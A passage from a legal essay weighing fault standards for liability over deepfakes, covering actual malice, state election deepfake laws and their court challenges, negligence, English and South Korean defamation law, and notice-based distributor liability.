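Deepfakes have added another argument for actual malice. An official caught on genuine footage can now claim that AI made it, an advantage Chesney and Citron call the "liar's dividend". If carelessness were enough for liability, he could send a denial to every station that had the footage and threaten to sue any that aired it anyway. A station with a true clip should eventually win, since a claimant has to prove falsity when the subject is of public concern. But it might first have to pay for a long dispute between experts over whether the clip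 is real, and an editor may drop the footage to avoid that expense.

### Falsehood after *United States v. Alvarez*

In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a new member of a California water board, told a public meeting that he was a retired marine who had received the Medal of Honor. He had never served. Prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act, which made it a federal crime to lie about having received a military decoration. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down the act by six votes to three.

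Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four justices, rejected the government's claim that false statements have no First Amendment protection. The law may punish defamation, fraud and perjury, but each involves some harm beyond the falsehood itself. Kennedy thought others could easily expose Alvarez's lie, and he suggested that the government put a list of medal winners online. "The remedy for speech that is false is speech that is true," he wrote. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, reached the same result under a less demanding test. He objected that the Act covered lies that hurt nobody, and he thought prosecuting people for lying was especially dangerous in politics.

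In *United States v. Alvarez*, the government cited the Supreme Court's libel cases, in which people lose their protection if they knowingly make false statements. Kennedy answered that the Court adopted the actual malice requirement to protect speech, and that it should not become a reason to restrict it. After *Alvarez*, a legislature cannot justify punishing someone for spreading a fake merely by showing that she knew it was fake.

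*Alvarez* helps defenders of actual malice less in ordinary defamation cases than they sometimes suggest. If a fabricated clip shows a woman taking a bribe, she has suffered one of the harms that Kennedy set apart, and the decision does not settle what she must prove about the sharer's state of mind. It does far more to undermine statutes that punish fabricated media without requiring proof that anyone was hurt, as several states' election laws do.

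### Election laws that reach distributors

Texas and California passed the first laws against election deepfakes in 2019, and at least 20 states had them by the summer of 2025, according to Stewart and Littau's *The Right to Lie with AI?* They think most of the common provisions will have trouble surviving First Amendment challenges and would prefer that AI companies watermark their output and online services label it. They also cite David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, who argued in 2018 that existing law already covered faked videos.

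Four of the state laws have led to federal rulings. The legislatures wrote four different tests of the distributor's state of mind.

| State | What the distributor must know, intend or disregard | Latest ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | She must "recklessly distribute" the item, "in reckless disregard of the risk of harming" a candidate's good name or chances of winning, or of changing how people vote | Permanent injunction, 30 January 2026 |
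| California (AB 2839) | She must "with malice, knowingly distribute" the item; malice means knowing that the content was false or recklessly disregarding the truth | Permanent injunction protecting the named challengers, 29 August 2025 |
| Minnesota | She "knows or acts with reckless disregard about whether" the item is a deepfake, and has "the intent to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election" | Appeals court left the law in force, 9 February 2026 |
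| Montana | She "knew or should have known" that the item is a deepfake | Judge barred enforcement against the challengers, September 2026 |

### Hawaii and the risk of harm

Hawaii's Act 191 applied from February of each election year until the general election. It covered realistic, digitally made depictions of things people had not said or done, if the item also argued for or against a candidate or ballot measure. A first offence was a petty misdemeanor. The Act defined "distribute" as conveying information by any means, and the state's lawyer conceded in court that this included a private message to one person.

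The Babylon Bee, a satirical website with nearly five million followers on X, challenged the Act together with Dawn O'Brien, who has about 7,500 followers on Facebook. O'Brien makes altered images and shares the Bee's. She wanted to post an AI-generated picture of Donald Trump endorsing Hawaii's Democratic governor, Josh Green, without the disclaimer the Act required, and she risked prosecution if she was reckless. A television station that had not helped make the picture could have broadcast it without liability, even knowing it was fake. A platform was exempt unless it knew the item was deceptive and intended to deceive someone in Hawaii.

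Judge Shanlyn Park struck the Act down in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026). Because the Act singled out speech by subject and treated speakers differently, she applied strict scrutiny, under which a state must show that its law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. She accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest, but found that Hawaii had not shown why fact-checking, public education and its existing laws on defamation and election fraud would not be enough.

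Park also held the Act unconstitutionally vague, mainly because of its fault standard. People could not know whether a post was legal without estimating its effect on voters, and officials would have to make the same estimate using their own judgment, which might depend on their politics. Park thought the mental element made the central prohibition harder to understand, though Hawaii's lawyers argued that it narrowed the Act.

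Recklessness about truth avoids this difficulty. A sharer can ask herself whether she doubts that the governor said the words in a clip, and whether he said them is a matter of fact. She has no comparable way to tell whether the clip will hurt his chances. Nearly everyone who campaigns also disregards the risk of changing votes, because they are trying to change them. O'Brien readily declared that she was at least reckless about persuading people to vote against Green. The Hawaii test therefore could not separate a deceiver from an ordinary opponent of the governor. Park did not make this comparison herself. She noted instead that defamation typically requires actual harm, while the Act required only a risk of it.

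### California, where the statute already required malice

AB 2839 is a better test of whether actual malice can save an election law, because its definition of malice closely follows the one in the New York Times case. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2024, after Christopher Kohls, who posts as "Mr Reagan", made a mock campaign advertisement in which an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her the "ultimate diversity hire". JURIST's *Federal court blocks California law regulating deepfakes ahead of election* (2024) reported that the law applied for 120 days before an election and in some cases for 60 days afterwards. Kohls sued, and Judge John Mendez provisionally blocked the law within weeks.

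His final ruling, in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), did not turn on the malice requirement. California argued that it was only punishing falsehoods meant to deceive and manipulate voters. Mendez replied that under *Alvarez* an intent to deceive is not enough. He had several other objections:

- The content had only to be "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate, and nobody had to show that it had done so.
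- Anyone who received the item could sue for damages, even against a person who had merely republished it.
- The law punished fakes that hurt a candidate and ignored fakes that helped one.
- The state's lawyer would not say whether the law covered the Harris video that had prompted the lawsuit.

He also rejected the parody exemption, which applied only if the maker added a disclaimer so large that it could fill the screen. He wrote that such a disclaimer "would kill the joke".

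A malice requirement does little for satirists, because they know they made the scene up. *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (Calvert, 2026) instead traces their protection to the Supreme Court's 1988 decision for Hustler magazine, which had printed a parody in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described losing his virginity to his mother in an outhouse. The Court held that a public figure must prove a false statement of fact as well as actual malice, and nobody could reasonably have taken the parody as fact. AI-made satire is harder to protect on this ground. California conceded that a voter could have thought the Harris video was real, and people who repost such videos often leave out the label.

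The two judgments support the defenders' general distrust of governments that police political falsehood. They are weaker evidence that actual malice is the right fault standard, because Mendez would apparently have struck down AB 2839 whatever state of mind it required. He suggested that California could limit suits to candidates whom false speech had harmed, as defamation law does. Those candidates would have to prove actual malice anyway.

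Park's injunction stops the state from enforcing Act 191 against anyone. Mendez's injunction protects only Kohls, the Babylon Bee and a third challenger, although his reasoning applies to everybody. Earlier the same month, Mendez also struck down AB 2655, which required platforms to remove election deepfakes that users reported, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025).

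### Minnesota and Montana

Minnesota's law has survived so far, but no court has decided whether it is constitutional. The original 2023 version covered anyone who knew or "reasonably should know" that an item was a deepfake. In 2024 legislators replaced "reasonably should know" with reckless disregard and added a penalty that disqualifies convicted candidates from office, as the challengers' lawyers explain in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024).

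Kohls challenged this law too, with Mary Franson, a Republican state representative. In January 2025 the district court found that the statute did not cover Kohls's videos, because he had labelled them as parody. But Franson could sue, because she had reposted a copy that Elon Musk had shared without the label, and so had reason to fear prosecution.

Franson still did not get an injunction. She had voted for the law in 2023 and waited 16 months before asking a court to block it. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Eighth Circuit agreed that the delay undercut the "sense of urgency" such a request normally carries. The court later refused to rehear the case.

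Musk's company X Corp. also challenged Minnesota's deepfake law. In December 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino ruled that X could not pursue its claim under Section 230 because it had not shown that it was likely to break the law. X did not claim that it ever spread deepfakes to injure a candidate or sway an election. She wrote that X was "agnostic about a user's motivation", according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. The intent requirement therefore protects X from prosecution but has also made the law harder for it to challenge. As of the latest report, Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*, the attorney general had asked the judge to dismiss X's amended complaint as well.

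Montana chose the lowest fault standard of the four and applied it to the fewest people. The Montana Code Annotated's *Use of deepfakes in election communications and electioneering communications* (2025) covers people and organisations "working in an official election capacity" who pay for or sponsor a deepfake shortly before voting. It does not cover an ordinary user who reposts one without payment. Satire and advertisements with the required disclosure are exempt.

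In September 2026 a federal judge barred Montana from enforcing its AI campaign ad law against a former legislator and a political committee (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*). The judge considered the law likely unconstitutional (MediaPost, 2026, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*). This is the most recent of the rulings, but it is poor evidence that the phrase "should have known" was the decisive problem, because the law also compels disclosures on political speech. Park and Mendez both objected to compelled disclaimers in states where the fault standard was higher.

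### When every sharer was honest

Suppose a fabricated video shows a county's elections director shredding ballots. Thousands of people share it, and a local newspaper embeds it in a story. The sharers and the newspaper all believe the video is real, and nobody can find its maker. Because the director is a public official, she would lose a suit against the newspaper or any sharer whom Section 230 does not already protect. She has lost her reputation and perhaps her job, and no court has declared that the video is false.

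Justice Byron White, who wrote the *St. Amant* opinion, had concluded by 1985 that the Court struck the wrong balance in 1964. He objected that a claimant who fails to prove actual malice may get no finding on whether the story was true, which leaves the public misinformed about its officials. White thought the Court could have protected the press by limiting damages instead of requiring claimants to prove so much about the publisher's state of mind.

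Defenders of actual malice can answer that an honest sharer will usually correct the mistake, as Cuomo and Benny Johnson did. But the law does not require anyone to correct a post, and a correction may not reach the people who saw the original.

A court could declare a story false without awarding damages. In 1985 Charles Schumer, then a congressman, introduced a bill that would have let public figures sue for such a declaration without proving fault. It did not pass. A similar rule would answer much of White's complaint without exposing publishers to ruinous awards. Publishers would still have to pay lawyers to defend true stories, so some pressure to stay silent would remain.

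In the Minnesota case, the court imposed a mild penalty for honest carelessness. Attorney General Keith Ellison filed a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a professor who studies deception, to show that counter-speech could not cope with deepfakes. Neither man had noticed that it cited an article ChatGPT had invented. The judge threw out the declaration and told Ellison that he had a "personal, nondelegable responsibility" to check what he filed. The court held Ellison to a duty of care even though he had passed on the fabrication honestly, but he lost only a piece of evidence. Unlike people who post on X, lawyers have accepted such duties as a condition of practising.

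Counter-speech means answering a falsehood publicly instead of punishing it. Calvert traces the doctrine to *Whitney v. California* (1927), in which Justice Louis Brandeis preferred more speech to enforced silence "if there be time" to expose the falsehood. The experts in Hawaii mainly disputed whether there is time. The state's expert said that political deepfakes are realistic and memorable, and that they spread too fast to answer. The challengers' expert replied that the same is true of written misinformation, and that crowd-sourced fact-checking reduces its spread. In California, the challengers' expert pointed to Community Notes, the user-written corrections on X, and to Grok, X's chatbot.

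Both judges sided with the challengers and found that Hawaii and California had failed to show that counter-speech would not work. Strict scrutiny puts the burden of proof on the state, so these rulings do not establish that counter-speech works.

Counter-speech works best when a trusted record exists. Kennedy could propose a list of medal winners because the government knows who they are. Ocasio-Cortez could point to the published record of what members say in the House. The elections director might have security footage, but nobody records most private conversations. Someone falsely shown in one can deny that the video is real, but a guilty person would deny it too.

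The director could also sue the maker if someone identified him, as sometimes happens. Before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, voters received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote. Investigators traced the calls through the telephone companies to Steve Kramer, a political consultant. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, although a state jury later acquitted him of criminal charges. Investigators can't trace an anonymous account on a foreign server through licensed carriers in the same way, and a judgment against its owner may be impossible to collect.

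All of these replies are stronger for officials than for private people. The elections director can call a press conference, and reporters will come. If the video showed a temporary poll worker, she would have no press office and no audience, and she would not have sought public attention. Justice Powell gave these reasons for treating Gertz differently from an official, and they are good reasons to reject Brennan's wider rule. In most states the poll worker could recover from the newspaper by proving that it was careless. Under Brennan's rule she would have to show that its editors doubted the video, and in this example none of them did.

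## The case for a duty to check before publishing

Critics of the 1964 rule see little reason to require the elections director to prove more than the poll worker when suing a professional publisher. They think a newsroom owes reasonable care to anyone it depicts. A station should pay for the damage if it airs a fabricated bribe without making a phone call, but not if it checks properly and still gets it wrong.

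### Why a recording calls for more care than a rumour

People can discount a written claim that an elections director shredded ballots if they distrust the unnamed man who made it, but a fabricated video seems to show them the act directly. *The (Minimal) Persuasive Advantage of Political Video over Text* (Wittenberg et al., 2021) reports two experiments with more than 7,000 Americans. Those who saw a clip were more likely to believe the event had happened than those who read a transcript, but their political attitudes moved only slightly more. This is weak support for a duty to check meant to protect elections, but better support for one meant to protect reputations, because the director's reputation is ruined if people believe she shredded the ballots.

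Fakes have also become easy to make and send. George Burnett had to give the Saturday Evening Post his name with his story. Anyone with a free app can now send a similar accusation, as an anonymous recording, to every newsroom in a state in an afternoon. Justice Brennan was worried about honest error in 1964, but a person who sends fakes to newsrooms is counting on them not to check.

The newsroom is also the last party able to prevent the harm. Its audience sees the clip only after a professional has vouched for it, and the person depicted may first learn of it when the audience does.

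Supporters of a duty to check have an answer to the riot example, in which a nervous lawyer makes a station drop 30 genuine clips. In defamation law, the duty protects only people whom a clip identifies and discredits. The station could air unconfirmed footage of a burning car because it defames nobody, but it would need to take care over a clip that appears to show a named shopkeeper starting the fire.

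### What American courts already ask of journalists

American journalists have for half a century had a duty to check what they publish about private people, because most states chose negligence after *Gertz*. Under the Restatement, courts hold a professional publisher to the skill normal in its trade and consider how much time the publisher had, how useful the information was to the public and how badly it would hurt someone if false.

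*Memphis Publishing Co. v. Nichols*, a 1978 decision of Tennessee's highest court, shows how little checking may be needed to avoid a misleading report. A newspaper reported that a woman had gone to Ruth Nichols's home, found her own husband there with Nichols and shot Nichols. Readers could easily infer an affair, but Nichols's husband and two neighbours were also in the room. The reporter had relied on the police arrest report and could have learned who else was there from a second police document. The court sent the case back for a jury to consider at trial whether the newspaper had used reasonable care in checking the story.

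In *Chapadeau v. Utica Observer-Dispatch* (1975), New York's highest court ruled for a newspaper that had wrongly reported that a schoolteacher was at a drug party. The writer had consulted two authoritative agencies, and at least two people on the desk had checked the copy. New York required private claimants to prove "gross irresponsibility", which is harder than proving negligence, but these checks would probably have helped the newspaper under either test.

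These cases partly answer the complaint that jurors judge a newsroom with hindsight, because the claimant has to name a check that was available at the time and would have exposed the error. In *Nichols*, that check was reading one document.

The law also limits damages for carelessness. In August 2026 a jury in Tuscaloosa awarded $9.25 million to Kai Spears, a former University of Alabama basketball player. The New York Times, relying on an anonymous person familiar with the investigation, had reported that he was in a car involved in a fatal shooting. It corrected the story within days, according to CBS News' *New York Times defamed ex-college basketball player Kai Spears* (2026). Kennedy (2026), in *Kai Spears*, notes that $7.5 million of the award was punitive and expects an appeal. *Gertz* does not allow punitive damages for mere carelessness in a story about a public matter, so negligence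 alone could have supported at most the remaining $1.75 million.

### The justices who want to revisit the 1964 rule

Gorsuch (2021), in *Shkelzen Berisha v. Guy Lawson, et al*, set out the case that the actual malice rule no longer fits the press. Guy Lawson's book about three young arms dealers from Miami had linked Berisha to the Albanian mafia. Berisha denied it and said Lawson had relied on flimsy sources. The lower courts treated Berisha as a public figure and ruled for Lawson without deciding whether the account was true. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

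Gorsuch dissented from that refusal. He argued that in 1964 publishing required printing presses or a broadcasting licence, and the companies that could afford them often employed fact-checkers. Readers paid for news they trusted, so publishers had a reason beyond libel law to be accurate. Since then many newspapers have failed, and online outlets earn money from whatever gets clicks. He concluded that "publishing without investigation, fact-checking, or editing has become the optimal legal strategy".

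The Media Law Resource Center replied that he misunderstands how news organisations operate under the 1964 rule. The Trump Media case gives the reply some support, since Drew Harwell's research made the Washington Post's reporting much easier to defend. But research helps a defendant under that rule only when it supports the story. If a producer sends a clip to her verification desk and learns that it "looks off", she has created the evidence a claimant needs, which she could have avoided by not asking. Under a negligence test, asking would help her whatever the answer, provided she acted sensibly on it. This is the best argument for changing the rule, and it holds even if newsrooms are no more careless than they were in 1964.

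Gorsuch also objected that the category of public figure has grown. A Tennessee court treated a man as a public figure partly because he had advertised his jet-ski business in an online newsgroup. The appeals court in Berisha's own case thought that people could become public figures by publicly defending themselves. On that view, the victim of a deepfake could become one by denying that the clip is real, which she has to do if she wants anyone to know it is false. But the Supreme Court said in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) that people cannot make someone a public figure by defaming her, and a court that followed that decision closely would protect the victim.

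Thomas, who also dissented in Berisha's case, argued mainly from history. He returned to the point on 29 June 2026, when the Court declined without explanation to hear Alan Dershowitz's suit against CNN. Bomboy (2026) describes the petition as a direct challenge to the 1964 decision. Dershowitz, a retired Harvard law professor who had defended President Trump in the Senate, said CNN aired only part of an answer he gave there and made him look as if he had "lost his mind". CNN replied that other outlets had understood him in a similar way (Fortune, 2026). CNN did not need to authenticate anything, so a duty to check for fabrication would have done little to help Dershowitz.

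Thomas (2026) wrote in *Dershowitz v. Cable News Network, Inc.* that the actual malice standard has no basis in the Constitution's text, history or structure. In his view, the founding generation thought public figures had, if anything, stronger claims than other people. Gorsuch joined him, but the Court takes a case only if four justices vote to hear it.

The historical argument supports a stricter rule than a duty to check. In *Peck v. Tribune Co.* (1909), the Chicago Tribune had printed a whiskey advertisement that showed Elizabeth Peck's portrait with another woman's name and an endorsement from "a nurse". Peck was not a nurse and did not drink whiskey. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes held that the newspaper's honest mistake was no excuse. Under the old common law, a publisher of a false picture could be strictly liable, however carefully it had checked. Anyone who wants a negligence rule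 has to argue, as Gorsuch did, from its effect on publishers' incentives.

In *Liars* (2021), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein classifies falsehoods by the speaker's state of mind and by how large, likely and immediate the harm is. He argues that a lie that hurts nobody should usually remain lawful, while a merely negligent falsehood may lose protection if it is nearly certain to do grave harm. A broadcaster that airs a fake bribery clip without checking it may be only negligent, but the harm is likely to be serious and immediate. Sunstein worries especially about deepfakes, because viewers tend to treat a video as its own proof, and he would let governments regulate deepfakes that are not labelled as fake. He also doubts that every chilling effect is a loss, since fear of liability deters falsehoods as well as truths. His remedies are fairly mild. In *On Rumors* (2009), he suggested a right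 to demand a retraction and caps on damages, which would correct the record while reducing the cost of an honest mistake.

### How English courts test a publisher's conduct

A case against the Sunday Times led English law to hold publishers responsible for their checking. In 1994 the newspaper accused Albert Reynolds, who had just resigned as Irish prime minister, of misleading his parliament, and its British edition left out his account of events. In 1999 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, declined to adopt the American rule or to give political stories a special privilege. It protected responsible journalism but ruled against the Sunday Times. Lord Nicholls listed ten matters that judges might consider, including the seriousness of the allegation, the reliability of the source, the steps taken to verify the information, the urgency of the story and whether the newspaper had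 sought the claimant's side.

Judges began to treat the list as a series of hurdles. In *Jameel v. Wall Street Journal Europe* (2006), the Lords told them to be more flexible. A Saudi businessman's company had asked the newspaper to hold a story for a day so that he could comment, and the newspaper had refused. It won anyway. Parliament then replaced the judge-made defense with section 4 of the Defamation Act 2013, which applies to everyone and not just journalists. A case now runs roughly as follows:

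1. The claimant shows that the statement defames him and has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to his reputation. He does not have to prove that it is false.
2. The publisher can defend the statement as true, but must prove it.
3. If she can't, she must show that the statement concerned a matter of public interest and that she reasonably believed it was in the public interest to publish it.
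4. The judge considers all the circumstances and makes allowance for editorial judgment. A publisher who gives an accurate, impartial account of a dispute does not have to verify the allegations.

The burden of proof is the biggest difference from American negligence. If the senator sued in England, the producer would have to show from her notes and emails what she did and why it was enough. Her failure to call the senator's office would seriously weaken her defense but would not automatically defeat it. In *Serafin v. Malkiewicz* (2020), a case against a small Polish-language newspaper, the UK Supreme Court said that judges will always consider whether a publisher invited comment, but that calling an invitation to comment a "requirement" goes too far.

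English judges usually decide these cases without a jury and publish their reasons. This reduces the risk of hindsight and gives newsrooms written guidance, but it also lets judges assess editorial decisions in detail. The publisher's belief must also stay reasonable while the material remains available. The journalist Carole Cadwalladr successfully defended a 2019 talk about Arron Banks, a Brexit donor, for the period before April 2020, when the Electoral Commission accepted that there was no evidence he had broken the law. In 2023 the Court of Appeal held her liable for the talk's continued publication after that.

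### What South Korea's law requires

South Korea's legislature passed its amendment to the Network Act on 24 December 2025, and the law took effect on 7 July 2026. Critics call it a "fake news" law and have concentrated on its fivefold damages. According to BKL's *Korea Tightens Rules on False and Manipulated Information* (2025), a law firm's summary, it covers content that is wholly or partly untrue and content that someone has altered so that others will take it for fact. Satire and parody are exempt. The law sets different fault standards for different penalties:

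1. Anyone who causes damage by distributing such content online, deliberately or negligently, owes compensation. If the loss is real but hard to measure, a court may award up to 50 million won, about $33,000.
2. A court may award up to five times the loss against someone who posts as a business, knew that the item was false or manipulated, and intended to harm others or make an unjust profit.
3. A publisher can escape the higher award if it acted in the public interest.
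4. The media regulator may fine a commercial poster up to 1 billion won for distributing an item at least twice after a court has finally ruled against it.

The fivefold award therefore requires more than American actual malice. Reckless disregard is not enough, and neither is knowledge of falsity without a harmful or dishonest purpose. Ordinary damages enforce the duty to take care. Korean courts already had a similar rule. For decades they have excused publishers who acted in the public interest and had good grounds to believe a defamatory report.

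The Korea Times' *Korea's 'fake news' law is in force* (2026) reports the regulator's assurance that public-interest reports are exempt from enhanced damages if the outlet had reasonable grounds to believe them. In theory the exemption adds little, because an outlet that believed its report did not know it was false. In practice it may give editors a quick way to rebut a claimant who alleges knowledge. BKL adds that a defendant can ask the court for an early ruling that a claim for enhanced damages is an abusive attempt to suppress criticism.

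The national journalists' association warned of an "unavoidable chilling effect" from repeated large claims, according to Kim (2026) in *South Korean law targeting 'fake news' takes effect*. *Amended ICT Network Act Infringes on Freedom of Expression*, in The Asia Business Daily, reported that a senior expert on the legislature's staff had warned that banning content merely because it was false could restrict free expression excessively. But Seong Jae Min, a communications professor quoted by DW, argues that online falsehoods spread too fast for the older remedies.

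The first published decisions came from the Korea Internet Self-Governance Organization (KISO), an industry body that advises Naver, Kakao and other companies on users' complaints. By early September it had received 27 reports and decided 23, according to Lee (2026), in *Two Months Since the False and Manipulated Information Act Took Effect*. It found that none of these 23 met the law's definition of prohibited information. Nineteen of the 27 concerned things like restaurant reviews and product promotions. One guesthouse listing used a photograph of a foreign luxury hotel's lobby. KISO accepted that some of the posts were false or manipulated but found no harmful intent or no infringement of anyone's rights. Some images that seemed to be AI-generated stayed up for these reasons. These decisions are little guide to how a court would treat a newsroom, but they show how much a requirement of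 knowledge and bad purpose excludes.

Suppose the producer believes the fabricated clip of the senator is real and posts it on the station's website after checking the account and the senator's schedule, but without calling her. The rules lead to quite different results.

| Rule | What decides the case | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| United States, senator | Whether the producer seriously doubted the clip | Station wins |
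| United States, private person in most states | Whether the station was careless | Station probably pays for actual injury |
| England, any claimant | Whether the station can prove that its belief was reasonable | Station probably pays, unless there was a good reason not to call |
| South Korea, ordinary damages | Whether the station was careless | Station may owe the proven loss |
| South Korea, fivefold damages | Whether the station knew, and meant to do harm or profit unjustly | Station wins |

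### What a reasonable check would include

In its August 2023 guidance on generative AI, the Associated Press told staff to try to find the source of the original content, run a reverse image search and look for similar reports from trusted media. It also told them not to use an item if they had "any doubt at all" about its authenticity. This is a stricter standard than the "serious doubts" in *St. Amant*, which suggests that a careful newsroom already asks more of itself than the law does.

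A court applying negligence could fairly expect an outlet to do the following before it airs a clip that accuses an identifiable person of wrongdoing:

- **Watch all of it.** This should have saved Chris Cuomo, whose clip carried a watermark calling it parody.
- **Find the earliest copy and contact whoever posted it.** Someone who recorded a real event can usually say where she was standing and may have more footage.
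- **Compare it with independent records.** A transcript, a schedule or another camera may settle the matter, and the absence of any other report is a warning, as Senator Lee realised seconds too late.
- **Call the person depicted.** The outlet should allow a reasonable time for an answer and investigate any specific evidence that comes back.
- **Read any label or provenance record.** Such a record is signed data about where a file came from and how it was edited. Many genuine files have none, so its absence proves little.

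Most of these steps take minutes. Detection software may help, but it can flag real media as fake and miss fakes, and an editor who only runs a clip through a detector has hardly checked it.

A duty to check is harder to apply when every step is inconclusive. Suppose someone anonymously posts a recording of a private dinner in which the senator seems to accept the money. The senator and the donor both say it is fake, and nobody else was there. The producer has done her checks and still doesn't know whether it is real. A duty to check is then no longer enough, and she needs a rule about publishing unconfirmed accusations.

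The seriousness of the accusation should determine how much checking is required before publication. If a clip would end a career and nothing corroborates it, a reasonable editor waits for a second source, as she would with an anonymous phone call. Labeling the clip "unverified" would not protect her from liability under the American republication rule. Defenders of the actual malice standard rightly object that some genuine recordings of bribery will go unaired. But the editor can keep reporting, and if the recording is genuine, she may find a second source.

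### Who decides what is reasonable

If a profession sets its own standard of care, it can choose an easy one. Under the Restatement, journalistic custom is relevant but does not control the result. The Illinois Supreme Court was more suspicious of custom in *Troman v. Wood* (1975). It pointed out that a standard based on local newspaper practice would let the only newspaper in a town set its own, and it adopted ordinary reasonable care instead.

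In American negligence law, following industry custom is not always a defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm they would have avoided with working radios. Most tugs did not carry them. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, because an entire industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device. By the same reasoning, once provenance records were common and easy to read, a newsroom could not excuse its failure to check them by saying that its competitors ignored them too.

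In South Korea, the industry association KISO has written guidelines for applying the new law. Hwang Chang-geun, a law professor who helped present the draft, said courts might in practice use the guidelines to interpret the law when awarding damages, according to Digital Today. Other speakers objected that an industry association's rules should not have that power without more procedural control. The objection is reasonable, since KISO's members are platforms and most defendants in damages suits will be people who post on them. A better arrangement would let newsrooms publish their own verification rules and let courts treat a breach as some evidence of carelessness, while leaving courts free to find the rules inadequate. Newsrooms might respond by writing vaguer rules, which is one reason not to treat a breach as conclusive.

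### A two-person outlet and a wire agency

The Associated Press can send a reporter to the hotel, but a rule that required the same of a married couple running a county news site would close the site. The Kansas Supreme Court allowed for this difference in *Gobin v. Globe Publishing* (1975) by comparing a publisher with careful publishers in the same or similar communities. That standard takes sensible account of resources but is open to the Illinois court's objection.

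American law already spares small outlets some of this checking. Under the wire service defense, which dates from a 1933 Florida decision, a newspaper that reprints an agency's story is generally not negligent unless it knows the story is false or something in the text should make it suspicious. So the couple could run the agency's report about the senator's clip without repeating the agency's checks. They could not do the same with a post from an anonymous account on X, because the defense depends on the source's reputation for accuracy.

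South Korea limits its fivefold award to people who have published at least three other items in the previous three months, earned revenue from posting, and have 100,000 subscribers or an average of 100,000 monthly views, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. A two-person YouTube channel can meet these criteria, while a newspaper with a larger staff but few online readers might not. Shin & Kim advises creators to set up checks before publishing, although the higher damages require actual knowledge. Audience is a better measure than headcount of the harm a false clip can do, but it is a poor measure of how much checking an outlet can afford.

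A publisher's size should therefore affect only its duty to make expensive checks. The couple can watch the whole clip, search for other reports and telephone the senator. Nobody should expect them to hire a forensic analyst, though a national network with a week to spare might reasonably hire one. In the English case *Economou v. de Freitas* (2018), the Court of Appeal similarly did not expect a bereaved father who had criticised prosecutors in the press to investigate as a journalist would, and it upheld his public-interest defense.

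The couple's hardest cases will be local. Larger outlets will probably establish whether a clip of a senator is real, so the couple can wait. But they may be the only journalists covering a clip of the county's elections director. If they can't confirm it, a duty of care may prevent them from showing a genuine recording to the voters who most need to see it. If they air it without checking and it is fake, the director has nowhere else to get her side reported.

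## The case for liability that begins with notice

An elections director may know that a ballot video is fake before anyone else does, but nobody who can take it down has to listen to her. Some lawyers would have liability start with her complaint. In their view, an amplifier is not liable for unknowingly passing on a fake, but it becomes responsible for keeping the fake in circulation once it receives notice that identifies the item and explains why it is false, fabricated or unlawful.

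A notice rule demands less than a duty to check, because people who share media need not inspect anything until they receive a complaint. It also reaches the sharers Pfefferkorn describes, who escape liability under *St. Amant* because they never doubt anything. A claimant can produce the complaint she emailed much more easily than she can prove that someone had doubts.

### A library, a tavern and a bookshop

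Courts applied a version of this rule to distributors long before the internet. In the late 1890s Mudie's, a large London lending library, kept lending a book that libelled a man named Edward Vizetelly. Nobody there had noticed the publisher's advertisements in two periodicals asking for copies to be returned. A director testified that it was cheaper to risk an occasional libel suit than to employ someone to read the books. In 1900 the Court of Appeal upheld an award of £100 against the library.

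The notice in *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952) was more direct. Someone had written on the wall of the men's toilet in a California tavern that a woman was sexually available, with her telephone number. Her husband called and told the bartender to remove it. The bartender said he was busy and would do it when he got around to it. An appeals court held that a jury could find the tavern's owner had republished the libel by leaving it there.

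Mudie's had only missed a warning it should have seen, which is closer to negligence than to ignoring a complaint. The Restatement's "reason to know" test covers both cases.

The US Supreme Court gave part of the rule constitutional force in *Smith v. California* (1959). Los Angeles had made it a crime to keep an obscene book in a shop, even if the bookseller didn't know what was in it, and a court had sentenced a bookseller, Eleazar Smith, to 30 days in jail. Justice Brennan reasoned that a bookseller facing such a law would tend to stock only what he had inspected, so the public would lose lawful books along with obscene ones. He used the same argument five years later in *New York Times v. Sullivan*.

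*Smith v. California* left open how much a bookseller must know about a book before he can be punished for selling it, including whether a city could require him to look into one that seemed suspicious. Brennan observed that a prosecutor could prove awareness by circumstantial evidence. *Smith* therefore rules out strict liability for distributors but does not give them immunity until somebody complains. Its reasoning fits a platform that receives millions of new posts a day better than it fits a producer who chooses every clip she airs.

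### How platforms escaped the distributor rule

Early online services did not know whether the law would treat them as distributors, like bookshops, or as publishers, like newspapers. In 1991 a federal judge in New York treated CompuServe as a distributor and dismissed a libel claim over a newsletter that the service carried but had not seen. Four years later a New York state judge treated CompuServe's competitor Prodigy as a publisher, partly because Prodigy deleted offensive messages. A service could reduce its legal risk by not moderating at all. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, which states that no provider or user "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else supplies, but does not mention distributors.

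*Zeran v. America Online* (1997) decided what that omission meant. In April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted an advertisement on an AOL bulletin board for T-shirts with jokes about the dead. It told buyers to call "Ken" and gave the home number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with it. Zeran told AOL, which promised to remove the post but refused to publish a retraction. More posts followed. Within five days he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes, and an Oklahoma City radio host then read the advertisement on air and urged listeners to call. Zeran could not change the number because he ran his business on it.

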